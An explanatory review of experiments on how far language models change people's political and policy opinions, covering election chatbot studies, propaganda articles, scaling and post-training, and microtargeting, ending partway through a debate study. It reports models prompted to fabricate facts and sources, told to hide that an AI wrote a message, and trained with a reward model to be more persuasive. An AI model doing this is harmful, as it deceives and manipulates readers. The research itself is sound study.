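# The language-model persuasion experiments that came before the chatbot election studies

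## How do researchers measure whether a language model changes minds?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes replies to written instructions. ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on LLMs. Since the early 2020s, psychologists and political scientists have run experiments in which people read something an LLM wrote, or talk with one, and then report their opinions. The two largest chatbot election studies came out on 4 December 2025. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots promote candidates in three national elections. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had them promote positions on hundreds of British political issues. The second study concerns policies, not candidates,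 but Beckwith's news release, *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, presents the two as companion papers with overlapping authors. Both used methods that smaller experiments had already tried on GPT-3, GPT-4 and other models of their time.

### Models, prompts and training

A prompt is the text that a person gives an LLM. In a persuasion experiment, the researchers write most of it in advance, and participants never see that part. In their prompt for the American election, Lin and colleagues named the candidate to promote and asked for a respectful, fact-based tone. Their software then added the participant's voting intention, rating of the candidates and most important issue. Giving the model such facts so that it can fit its arguments to the person is called personalisation.

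A model's size is its number of adjustable values, or parameters. The smallest model that Hackenburg and colleagues tested has 0.5 billion parameters, and the largest with a published count has 405 billion. OpenAI does not disclose the number for models such as GPT-4o, so the researchers ranked all their models by the estimated computation used to train them.

After a model has learned from general text, further training, called post-training, shapes how it responds. Companies use it to turn a raw model into a chat assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues also used it to make models more persuasive. They trained some models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from their first experiment. For others, they built a second model that predicted how much a reply would shift the participant's opinion. At each turn, the system drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the largest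 predicted shift. Anyone comparing commercial models has to consider both size and post-training, because companies often change the two together and publish little about either.

### The steps of an experiment

Researchers usually recruit through online panels, which are pools of people who take surveys for pay. Lin and colleagues drew their American participants from two panels, Prolific and CloudResearch Connect. These participants are not a random sample of voters. Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their convenience sample to match the British population on age, sex and education and got substantively the same results, but reweighting cannot remove every difference. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee pointed out that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than voters in a real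 campaign, who are distracted or cynical.

A computer then randomly assigns each participant to a treatment or a control group. Members of the control group get no persuasive text or have a conversation on an unrelated subject. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, so a later difference in opinion must come from the treatment or from chance. The comparison becomes less reliable if more people quit one group than another. In the American election experiment, 2,457 people completed the opening questions and 2,306 finished, and Lin and colleagues found no sign that dropping out depended on which chatbot a person had talked to.

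Participants in the treatment group either read a single fixed message once, usually 200 to 250 words long, or have a dialogue with the model, in which it replies to what they write. Participants in both groups then rate a candidate or a policy statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between the treatment and control groups.

Some experiments ask people how persuasive they found a message, which is different from measuring whether their attitudes changed. Bai and colleagues observe in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* that the two often go together, but people can come to like a message more without changing their attitude.

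### A worked example

Suppose 400 people rate the statement "Bus travel should be free for everyone under 25" on a scale where 100 means full agreement. Half then talk with a chatbot that argues for free travel, and the other half discuss cooking with one. Everyone then rates the statement again. In this invented data set, each row represents 40 people in each group.

| | Treated: before | after | change | Control: before | after | change |
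|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 55 | 70 | +15 | 55 | 60 | +5 |
| Row 2 | 35 | 35 | 0 | 35 | 25 | −10 |
| Row 3 | 70 | 90 | +20 | 75 | 85 | +10 |
| Row 4 | 60 | 55 | −5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 45 | 40 | −5 |
| Mean | 52 | 58 | +6 | 52 | 52 | 0 |

The final ratings average 58 in the treated group and 52 in the control group, so the estimated persuasive effect is 6 points. A different 400 people would have given a somewhat different result, and the confidence interval measures that uncertainty. Its width depends on how much the ratings vary. Their standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the mean, is 20.2 in both groups, so the standard error of the difference is √(20.2²/200 + 20.2²/200), or 2.02. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 10 points. If researchers repeated the experiment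 many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true effect. This interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Cohen's d expresses the same result in standard deviations. Dividing the 6-point shift by the standard deviation of 20.2 gives a d of about 0.30. This lets researchers compare studies that used different scales, but d also depends on how much participants' answers vary. If the standard deviation were 40, as might happen on an issue where most people sit near one end or the other, the same 6-point shift would give a d of 0.15.

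### Why results are hard to compare

That calculation didn't use the first ratings in the table. If the researchers compare the changes in ratings instead, the effect is still 6 points, but the interval shrinks to between 4.3 and 7.7, because people's changes vary less than their opinions do. This added precision is the main reason to ask before and after. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) asked participants the same three policy questions both times, following recent advice in political science. The drawback is that a repeated question may show people what the study is about.

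A before-and-after change means little without a comparison group. For example, people who start at the top of a scale can only move down. Among Canadians who favoured Mark Carney and had already put their chance of voting at 100%, the average fell by 1.2 points after a conversation with a pro-Carney chatbot. Lin and colleagues found similar drops in Poland and attributed them to this ceiling rather than to the chatbot.

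The size of the measured effect also depends on the comparison. An experiment that compares an LLM's text with a human's can find no difference whether both texts persuade or neither does, so researchers need a control group to distinguish the two cases. Comparing people who talked with opposing chatbots adds the effects of the two chatbots together. Lin and colleagues used both a control group and opposing chatbots in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Strong opponents of the measure talked with either a chatbot that urged a yes vote or a control chatbot that argued cats are better than dogs, and the first group ended up 14.8 points more favourable to the measure. People with middling views talked with either a yes chatbot or a no chatbot, and the gap between the two groups was 22.7 points. This difference is larger partly because it includes the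 effects of both chatbots.

How far people's opinions move also depends on the subject. Participants have few counterarguments to a factual claim they have never heard before, while their opinions about a famous politician rest on years of news and party loyalty. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which voters moved more when they received information about candidates they knew less about. A shift of fifteen points on an obscure claim may therefore take no more skill than a shift of three points on a presidential candidate.

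Most experiments take the final rating within minutes, so they can't show whether a change lasts. Lin and colleagues contacted their American participants again more than a month later, and 84% came back. From each person's immediate and later changes, the researchers estimated that about 34% of an immediate shift in candidate preference remained, or 25% if everyone who didn't return had gone back to their old view. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, report the figure as roughly one-third. But when Lin and colleagues directly compared the two randomly assigned groups at follow-up, the remaining gap was 26% of the original, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Only the direct comparison relies on random assignment. The 34% figure also counts shifts in opinion that the chatbots did not cause, so the evidence for lasting change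 in this experiment is weaker than that figure suggests.

The measured change may also include a demand effect, which is a change in answers that occurs because participants guess what the researchers want. Accounts differ on what participants in the election experiments knew. According to Nature Asia (2025), they knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to Lin and colleagues' supplementary information, the researchers told participants in the American experiment that the study was about how humans and AI interact and that the AI was neutral, and revealed its real instructions only at the end. Participants may still have guessed what the researchers wanted after three rounds of one-sided argument. Comparing them with a control group that had nothing to guess does not remove this effect.

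Preregistration limits what researchers can do after seeing their data. Before the experiment, they file a dated plan that fixes details such as the sample size, the outcome and the analysis, and readers can later check the paper against it. For one experiment in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues recruited 350 people, removed seven who failed attention checks, and analysed only the first 320 of the rest because their plan named that number. They reported that using all 343 made no difference.

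### The election studies

In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, run before the November 2024 election, participants first named the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them in a candidate and explained why. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that promoted either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and could search the web before replying. The researchers ran similar experiments with several language models before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In each experiment, participants rated their preference on a 0–100 scale with a candidate at each end.

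| Election | Candidates promoted | Participants | Gap between the two chatbots' groups, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Harris or Trump | 2,306 | 2.88 (2.02 to 3.74) |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney or Poilievre | 1,530 | 10.05 (7.52 to 12.57) |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski or Nawrocki | 2,118 | 9.94 (6.68 to 13.20) |

None of these three experiments had a neutral control group, so their figures are not persuasive effects in the sense of the worked example. The American figure of 2.88 points is the difference between people who heard the case for Harris and people who heard the case for Trump. Vargiu and Nai describe it as a gain of around 2–3 points for the candidate a chatbot favoured, which makes it sound like the effect of one conversation. In the Canadian data, the gap combines two movements, with participants moving 4.6 points towards Carney after talking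 with one chatbot and 5.2 points towards Pierre Poilievre after talking with the other.

The Canadian and Polish gaps come from participants whose chatbots used the standard prompt. For other participants, whose chatbots were told not to use facts or evidence, the gap was 5.9 points smaller in Canada and 7.7 points smaller in Poland. Removing personalisation in Poland reduced the gap by 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The American gap may be smaller because views of very familiar candidates are hard to change, but the experiments also used different models and took place in different years.

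One referee doubted that going from 100 to 98 on such a scale means much, and another noted that the study observed no actual behaviour, such as turnout or donations. Lin and colleagues did ask people how they would vote if the election were held that day. In an analysis they had not preregistered, the share choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after the pro-Harris conversation than after the pro-Trump one. This result answers the first objection better than the second, because it measures how people said they would vote, not what they did.

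Hackenburg and colleagues ran three much larger experiments, in which nearly 77,000 adults in the United Kingdom took part in about 91,000 dialogues on 707 political issues. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) lists public sector pay and mortgage rates among those issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on an issue before and after talking with one of 19 LLMs. Conversations had to last at least two turns and could run to ten, with an average of seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers varied the model, its post-training, the personalisation and the persuasive strategy in the prompt, and compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Some participants read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation, and the first experiment included a follow-up after one month.

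### The earlier experiments in order

Several of the earlier experiments circulated as preprints well before a journal published them. In 2023, Bai and colleagues released a first version of their work on short policy messages, and Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts did the same with a study of political microtargeting, which is personalisation based on traits such as age, party or religion. In 2024, Josh Goldstein and colleagues published their test of propaganda articles written with GPT-3, and two other teams, one led by Sandra Matz, published experiments on personalised messages. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published their dialogues about conspiracy theories in *Science* that year. The AI company Anthropic also released a comparison of successive models in 2024, and Salvi, Ribeiro and colleagues released the first version of the debate experiment they later published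 as *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In 2025, before the election studies, Hackenburg and colleagues published a comparison of single messages from models of many sizes, and Argyle and colleagues published their experiments on immigration and school policy.

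## Can a single text written by a model persuade, and do larger models do it better?

In late 2022, Bai and colleagues tested whether a short text by GPT-3 or its successor GPT-3.5 could change Americans' opinions about policy. In the first two experiments of *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, participants rated a public smoking ban or an assault weapons ban, read a text and rated the policy again. One group read a text by the model, a second read one by a member of the public, a third read a model text that an earlier participant had picked from a set of five, and a control group read about something irrelevant, such as the history of skiing.

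Compared with the control group, the model's messages raised support for the smoking ban by 3.6 points and for the weapons ban by 1.8 points on a 0–100 scale. The human messages raised support by 3.4 and 2.4 points. In a third experiment, which had no human writers, the model's messages on four other policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave, had an effect of 3.2 points. The hand-picked messages did about 0.9 points better than the unselected ones, though the interval for that difference just includes zero. About 94% of the people who read a model's message on the weapons ban thought a human had written it.

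These figures don't rule out a real difference between the model and the human writers. For the weapons ban, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.7 points in the humans' favour to 0.7 points in the model's, and 1.7 points is most of the human texts' effect. The messages also worked best on people who already leaned towards the policy. The estimated effect of a model's message was about 3 points larger for someone who began at 80 than for someone who began at 20, so part of the measured effect came from supporters becoming more supportive. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found that messages from GPT-4, a later model, also persuaded people, even when the model had no information about the reader.

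### Propaganda articles

In December 2021, a year before Bai and colleagues, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues compared GPT-3 with professional propagandists (*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 2024). They started with six real articles, each 151 to 308 words long, that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns originating in Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 one or two sentences containing the article's main point, plus three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects as examples of style. GPT-3 then wrote three articles per topic, 18 in all.

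The researchers also summarized each original in a one-sentence thesis. One was that most US drone strikes in the Middle East have targeted civilians, and another was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border. Each of the 8,221 American respondents first rated four of the theses without reading anything about them, which provided the control data. They then read articles on the other two topics and rated those theses.

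| What respondents had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the thesis |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3, all articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3, leaving out two articles that missed the thesis | 45.6% |
| GPT-3, edited prompt | 46.4% |
| GPT-3, edited prompt and best of three articles per topic | 52.7% |

GPT-3's articles did slightly worse than the originals, mainly because a few of them were poor. Two never made the intended claim, and once the researchers dropped those, the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. Editing the prompt helped about as much as dropping the two articles. The researchers corrected typos and grammatical errors in the example articles and replaced the excerpt with their own plain statement of the thesis. This second change gave GPT-3 the sentence that respondents would later rate, which the original propagandists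 did not have. Goldstein and colleagues recognised that their procedure might favour GPT-3 and also compared the articles on credibility and writing style, on which GPT-3 did at least as well as the originals.

The last row of the table deserves little weight. In a newsletter review with the same title as the paper, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Stafford points out that testing several articles and discarding the weaker ones has to raise the average of the rest. Some of the remaining articles will also have scored well by luck. A fair test would pick the best articles with one group of respondents and measure their effect on another.

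These effects look much larger than the 2 to 4 points in Bai and colleagues' experiments, partly because Goldstein and colleagues used a different measure. They counted the share of people who agreed, so someone who moved one step on their five-point scale, from neutral to "agree", counted in full. If 19.1% of readers did that and nobody else moved, the share agreeing would rise by 19.1 percentage points, as it did for GPT-3, but the average on a 0–100 scale would rise by only 4.8. The true average shift may well have been larger, because people can also move along the scale without crossing into agreement.

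The subject also matters, because few Americans had an opinion about Saudi funding for the border wall, and an article that reported it as fact was the only evidence they had. Stafford thinks it quite reasonable for people with no stake in a question to say in a survey that they agree with what they have just read. The result is therefore hard to interpret, since their agreement could reflect a new belief, a demand effect or politeness. The experiment also doesn't show whether respondents still agreed a week later.

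### A propaganda site that switched to AI

DC Weekly, a Russian-backed website, is a rare example of the same technology in actual use. It posed as an American news outlet and mixed invented stories about Ukraine with large amounts of material taken from elsewhere. Until September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles word for word from partisan and Russian state media. They then began using GPT-3 to rewrite articles, which became obvious when parts of their instructions appeared in the published text. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, compared the site's articles from before and after the switch.

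After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier period before. The articles also drew on a wider set of sources, since GPT-3 could give a mainstream news story the slant the operators wanted. The researchers had 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Articles from both periods increased agreement with their main claims. The older ones increased it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both cases.

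With only ten articles from each period, this comparison could miss a moderate loss of persuasiveness. The operators may also have changed other things in September 2023, such as staffing, which would affect the output figure. Still, the study supports the more practical half of Goldstein and colleagues' argument, that a model lets propagandists produce much more text without an obvious drop in quality. It doesn't show whether anyone outside the survey changed their mind.

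### Anthropic's comparison of Claude models

Neither team had tested whether better models are more persuasive. In April 2024 the AI company Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which compared several generations of its Claude models. The researchers chose 28 topics on which they expected few people to have settled views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote a claim on each side, 56 in all. For each claim, three participants each wrote an argument of about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. The models wrote arguments of the same length under four different prompts, which asked for a compelling case, asked for logical reasoning, told the model to act as an expert in rhetoric, or allowed it to make up facts and sources.

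The experiment had 3,832 participants. They rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it and rated their support again. Three people read each argument, and Anthropic averaged the changes in their ratings. Among its larger models, persuasiveness rose from Claude 1.3 to Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus. Among its compact models, Claude 3 Haiku was more persuasive than the older Claude Instant 1.2. Arguments written by humans had the highest average, but the difference between them and Claude 3 Opus's arguments was not significant. The prompt that allowed invented facts produced the most persuasive arguments.

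Anthropic described Opus as "roughly as persuasive" as humans, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. The difference between them was not statistically significant, but that could mean either that they were equally persuasive or that the experiment, with only three raters per argument, was too noisy to separate them. To support equality, the researchers would have had to show that the confidence interval around the difference excluded any gap large enough to matter.

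The control condition also fails to measure how much opinions shift when people are simply asked twice. Its participants read arguments by Claude 2 against indisputable facts, such as the temperature at which water freezes, and their ratings barely moved. This shows that they weren't answering at random, but someone with a vague opinion about space ethics, unlike someone rating a settled fact, might give a different answer the second time just because the researchers asked again. A better control group would have rated the same 56 claims twice with an unrelated text in between. Since every model faced the same procedure, this problem affects the size of the reported effects more than the ranking of the models.

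Newer Claude models wrote more persuasive arguments in Anthropic's experiment, but the results don't show why. Anthropic described them as a scaling trend, in which models become more persuasive as they get "larger and more capable". However, Claude 3 Opus also differs from Claude 1.3 in its training data and post-training, and Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts, so readers can't tell how much the two models differ in size.

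### Twenty-four models of different sizes

To help isolate the effect of model size, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, gave 22 freely downloadable models, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, the same post-training on 10,000 examples of instructions and good responses. They also tested two commercial models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Each of the 24 models wrote three messages on each of ten US policy issues, for a total of 720. Before giving their opinion, 25,982 American adults read one of these messages, a message written by a human, or nothing.

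A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. The researchers then fitted a line relating persuasion to the natural logarithm of the number of parameters:

persuasive effect = constant + 1.26 × ln(parameters)

Multiplying a model's size by ten adds ln 10, or about 2.30, to the logarithm of its parameter count, so the predicted gain is 1.26 × 2.30, or 2.9 points, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 4.3. The formula predicts the same gain for every tenfold increase, but each increase requires more additional parameters than the last. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds 63 billion, and the next 2.9 points require another 630 billion.

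*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the paper, presented this line as the main finding. Before publication, the researchers compared it with four other curves, and a log-logistic curve, which flattens out towards a ceiling, fitted somewhat better. On that curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, compared with 2.9 points on the original line. A power law, which fitted a little worse than the line, would imply a gain of perhaps 5 points for much larger models. The published title probably refers to "diminishing returns" because all of these curves rise ever more slowly as parameters are added, whereas a "log scaling law" is only one of them and no longer the best fit. The researchers had not preregistered the comparison, and the differences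 in fit were modest, so the forecasts for models beyond the tested range are uncertain.

Claude 3 Opus had the higher average persuasive effect of the two commercial models, but it was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages, which earlier research had found to be persuasive.

Larger models appeared to be more persuasive because they were better at completing the task. The researchers measured task completion by giving each message one point for readable English, one for staying on the topic and one for arguing the assigned side. When they adjusted for this score, the effect of size shrank towards zero and lost statistical significance. Models that averaged 2 or less out of 3 had no persuasive effect, and the two commercial models scored a perfect 3. Message length, readability, and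 emotional or moral language did not predict persuasiveness.

The simplest explanation for the larger models' advantage is that the smallest models often failed to produce a usable message, and that further growth added little once a model could reliably write 200 coherent words for the correct side. If so, even larger models can't gain any more by completing the task more reliably. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because the researchers could not randomly assign task completion, and a model that stays on topic more reliably probably also has more factual knowledge and better reasoning ability. The researchers concluded in the preprint that task completion "appears to account for" the larger models' advantage, but in the published version they treat it as one possible explanation.

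This could also reconcile the result with Anthropic's trend. All the Claude models were commercial products that could presumably write a coherent argument, so task completion is unlikely to explain why the newer ones persuaded better. Hackenburg and colleagues held post-training fixed across the downloadable models, while Anthropic let it vary from one generation to the next. Both results would follow if better post-training made models more persuasive and size alone did little beyond a certain point. Differences in training data could have the same effect, and neither experiment can rule that out.

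### Size, post-training and prompting in dialogue

In a 2025 *Science* paper on British political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues tested post-training directly, using conversations. A 200-word text by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points further. Across all models, ten times the training computation, a measure of size that also reflects the amount of training text, was associated with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion. The increase was 1.8 points among models that had received identical post-training, but 0.3 points among commercial models, whose developers each use their own post-training methods, with an interval that easily includes zero.

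The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believed that the two differed only in post-training. They noted that this gap is larger than the 3.2 points their fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. But the uncertainty around that prediction runs from about 2.1 to 4.3 points, so it is unclear which effect is larger. OpenAI has also not disclosed exactly what changed between the versions.

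For the models that Hackenburg and colleagues could train themselves, training on successful dialogues to imitate them had no measurable effect. Using a reward model, a second model that chose among draft replies, added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3. In the preprint, they report that it raised a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o or better. This increase appears to be the source of the abstract's claim that post-training raised persuasiveness by "as much as 51%". It doesn't show that such a system could run on a laptop, because the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, which is much larger than the Llama model that wrote the replies.

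*How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, concludes that "Post-training matters more than model scale". That fits the results for the small Llama model and the two versions of GPT-4o. It fits less well with the results of applying the researchers' reward model to commercial systems, where the average gain was only 0.6 points. That is less than the predicted gain from ten times the computation, possibly because those systems' drafts were too similar for choosing among them to matter much.

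Prompting made a difference of similar size. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight strategies. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible had an effect of 8.3 points, while an instruction to focus on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6, or 27% more. Prompts that told the model to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out their experiences sympathetically as canvassers sometimes do, were less effective than the basic one. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim, but the changes that raised persuasion also tended to lower accuracy. Telling a large Llama model to use fabricated information made it no more persuasive than the facts-and-evidence prompt did, whereas Anthropic had found a benefit from making things up.

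### Newer models against campaign advertisements

None of the experiments above compared a chatbot with the methods campaigns already use. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models released in 2025. In the first, some participants talked with a chatbot that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state tuition fees at state colleges. Others watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person making the same case, and a control group watched something unrelated. The chatbots raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points and the video raised it by 13.5.

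The chatbots were also more persuasive on the minimum wage, at 13.6 points versus 5.9, but this comparison is weaker. The planned video failed to display, so the researchers used an estimate from their earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the participants.

Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbots' lead to recent gains in general capability, noting that an earlier experiment with Claude 3.5 had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. They can't establish that from their experiment, because they didn't test an older model alongside the new ones. The chatbots also had far more room to argue, since they wrote more than 600 words in a typical conversation and could answer objections, while the video lasted a minute at most. The comparison is still useful to a campaign choosing between the two formats, provided that voters would talk to a chatbot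 for as long as paid participants did.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest average in one experiment, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest in a later one. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was at or near the bottom in both. The ranking by company was fairly stable, but some of the gaps were small compared with their margins of error.

Chen and colleagues did not reproduce the advantage of the facts-and-evidence prompt. They found no overall benefit in either of their two experiments, even though the first used the same wording as the *Science* paper. In the second, the prompt seemed to increase Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuasive effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points, but GPT-5's fell from 20.4 to 11.0. In the conversations, citing sources and numbers had no clear relation to how far people moved. Urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, was most strongly related to movement, though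 a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone who has already started to agree.

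## Does knowing who the reader is make a model more persuasive?

Political campaigns send different messages to different voters, hoping to give each the argument that suits them best. This helps only if people respond differently to the same argument. If the strongest case for sanctions on China is the strongest for almost everyone, a message built around the reader's age or religion will be no more persuasive and may leave out a better argument. Earlier research, which Hackenburg and Margetts review, mostly found that political messages move different groups by similar amounts, although one large study found that microtargeting helped on some issues. Writing a separate message for every voter used to be slow and expensive, but an LLM can do it in seconds. In July 2023, Hackenburg and Margetts tested whether tailoring messages to their readers made GPT-4 more persuasive.

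### One message for each reader

The 8,587 participants, all in the United States, first reported ten facts about themselves: age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. A web application put some of these facts into a prompt, and GPT-4 wrote an argument of about 200 words for that person. Its instructions were to fit its arguments, tone and style to the reader without mentioning the facts or revealing that an AI was writing. Each message defended a position on digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO or renewable energy. Participants then answered five questions about the issue.

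About 64% of participants read a message based on their real traits. Another 16% read what the researchers called the "best message", which GPT-4 wrote to persuade "a person" without being given any information about the reader. Another 10% read a message based on deliberately wrong traits, so a young Democrat might get one written for an elderly Republican. The remaining 10% were the control group and read no message.

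The researchers needed the wrong-traits group because their targeted and untargeted prompts differed in more than the traits. The targeted prompt told GPT-4 to act as an expert in microtargeting, which could change the message even if the facts about the reader were useless. The wrong-traits group read messages from the same targeted prompt, so any real difference between them and the correct-traits group must come from the accuracy of the traits. But a message written for somebody else may also put the reader off, which would make it easier to outperform. A campaign deciding whether to buy voter data would care more about the comparison with the untargeted message.

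The table gives the persuasive effects in points. The average gives more weight to issues with more precise estimates.

| Issue | Correct traits | Wrong traits | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

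On average, the targeted messages did slightly worse than the untargeted ones, at 4.83 points versus 6.20. A gap at least this large would occur about 23% of the time if the two kinds of message were equally persuasive (P = 0.226). The gap between correct-traits and wrong-traits messages was not significant (P = 0.152), but the gap between untargeted and wrong-traits messages was (P = 0.016). The first P value implies a 95% interval from about 3.6 points in favour of the untargeted messages to 0.8 points in favour of the targeted ones. The experiment therefore can't establish that targeting makes messages less persuasive on average, but it makes an average gain of more than a point unlikely.

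Targeted messages were less persuasive than untargeted ones on two issues, by about 40% on China (P < 0.001) and about 33% on NATO, where the difference only just reached significance. The NATO result is more informative because messages based on readers' correct traits did much better there than messages based on wrong ones. GPT-4 evidently used the traits in a way that affected readers, but the targeted messages were still less persuasive than the untargeted ones. Perhaps fitting the argument to the reader meant giving up a stronger general one. None of the messages on renewable energy had a significant effect, possibly because support was already very high.

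Giving GPT-4 more information about the reader didn't make its messages much more persuasive. Each prompt included a random number of traits, from one to nine, and each additional trait was associated with a gain of 0.13 points (P = 0.20). No single trait worked better than the others. Participants aged 46 or older responded more to targeted messages than younger people did, but this could be a chance finding, because the researchers also compared groups by gender, education, party, religion and political engagement and found no difference.

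### Demographics or personality?

In a letter to the journal, Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz argued that GPT-4 had not tailored the messages enough. They also argued that the lack of a gain was unsurprising because GPT-4 had used simple demographic facts instead of the richer psychological traits in their own research. Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the first point in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). Their original data had already suggested that the tailoring was slight. People who read a correctly targeted message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than readers of the untargeted one to think it would best persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves.

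They called the second objection "puzzling", because party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes and, unlike personality scores, are available to campaigns. They also denied concluding that personalisation can't work, and quoted their own suggestion that the result might be a lower bound. The reply is convincing about what campaigns can do with the data they have. It leaves open whether a model would be more persuasive with personality data, and the experiments that found it would be mostly measured something other than a change in attitude.

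In the first experiment of *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone advertisements written by GPT-3. One might be for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and the other for "someone who is reserved and quiet". Participants marked which they found more effective on an 11-point scale, and later took a personality test. For each standard deviation higher they scored on extraversion, their preference for the extravert's advertisement was 0.40 standard deviations stronger. Openness and conscientiousness showed a similar pattern, but agreeableness did not. When Matz and colleagues repeated the experiment with 471 people, the figure for extraversion fell to 0.29. Telling some of them that an AI had tailored the advertisements to personality made no significant difference.

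In the second study, participants divided 100 points among several appeals for climate action, each written for people with a particular moral outlook. Both measures record which tailored message a person prefers. Neither comparison includes an untargeted message, so the results are closer to Hackenburg and Margetts's contrast between correct and wrong traits than to their contrast with the "best message". Matz and colleagues measured effectiveness in other ways in their later studies.

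In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite real political advertisements from Facebook to appeal to people high or low in openness to experience, a personality trait that involves seeking out new things. In each experiment, about 800 British participants each rated how persuasive they found ten advertisements, on a scale from 1 to 5. For every standard deviation of mismatch between a person's openness and the advertisement's, the rating fell by 0.03 with ChatGPT's versions and by 0.01 with GPT-3's, though the GPT-3 result narrowly missed significance (P = 0.057). The original advertisements showed larger effects of 0.07 and 0.08.

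Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects add up, and estimate that removing a typical mismatch would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. But their simulation counts someone as persuaded if they rate an advertisement above the middle of the scale, whether or not their opinion has changed. They defend these ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived persuasiveness and attitudes or intentions. That correlation is too weak to convert a difference of 0.03 in ratings into a number of votes.

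### Ten-minute debates with GPT-4

The best-known evidence for personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a debating experiment with 900 Americans. It had 50 debates in each of twelve conditions, which varied the opponent (a human or GPT-4), whether the opponent had the participant's personal data, and the strength of prior opinions on the topic (weak, moderate or strong). The personal data were gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

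After a short survey, participants waited for the software to match them with an opponent and draw a proposition, for example that students should have to wear school uniforms. It also assigned them a side at random, whatever they believed. The debate then followed a timetable:

1. For one minute, before learning their side, participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 and reported how much they had thought about it.
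2. For four minutes, they set out their main arguments.
3. For three minutes, they answered their opponent's arguments.
4. For another three minutes, they replied to the rebuttal or restated their case.
5. Afterwards, they rated the proposition again and guessed whether their opponent was a human or an AI.

Salvi and colleagues reversed the ratings where necessary so that a higher score always meant more agreement with the opponent. They then estimated the odds that a participant's final score would exceed any given point on the scale, adjusting for the first rating. The baseline was human opponents who had no personal data about the participant.

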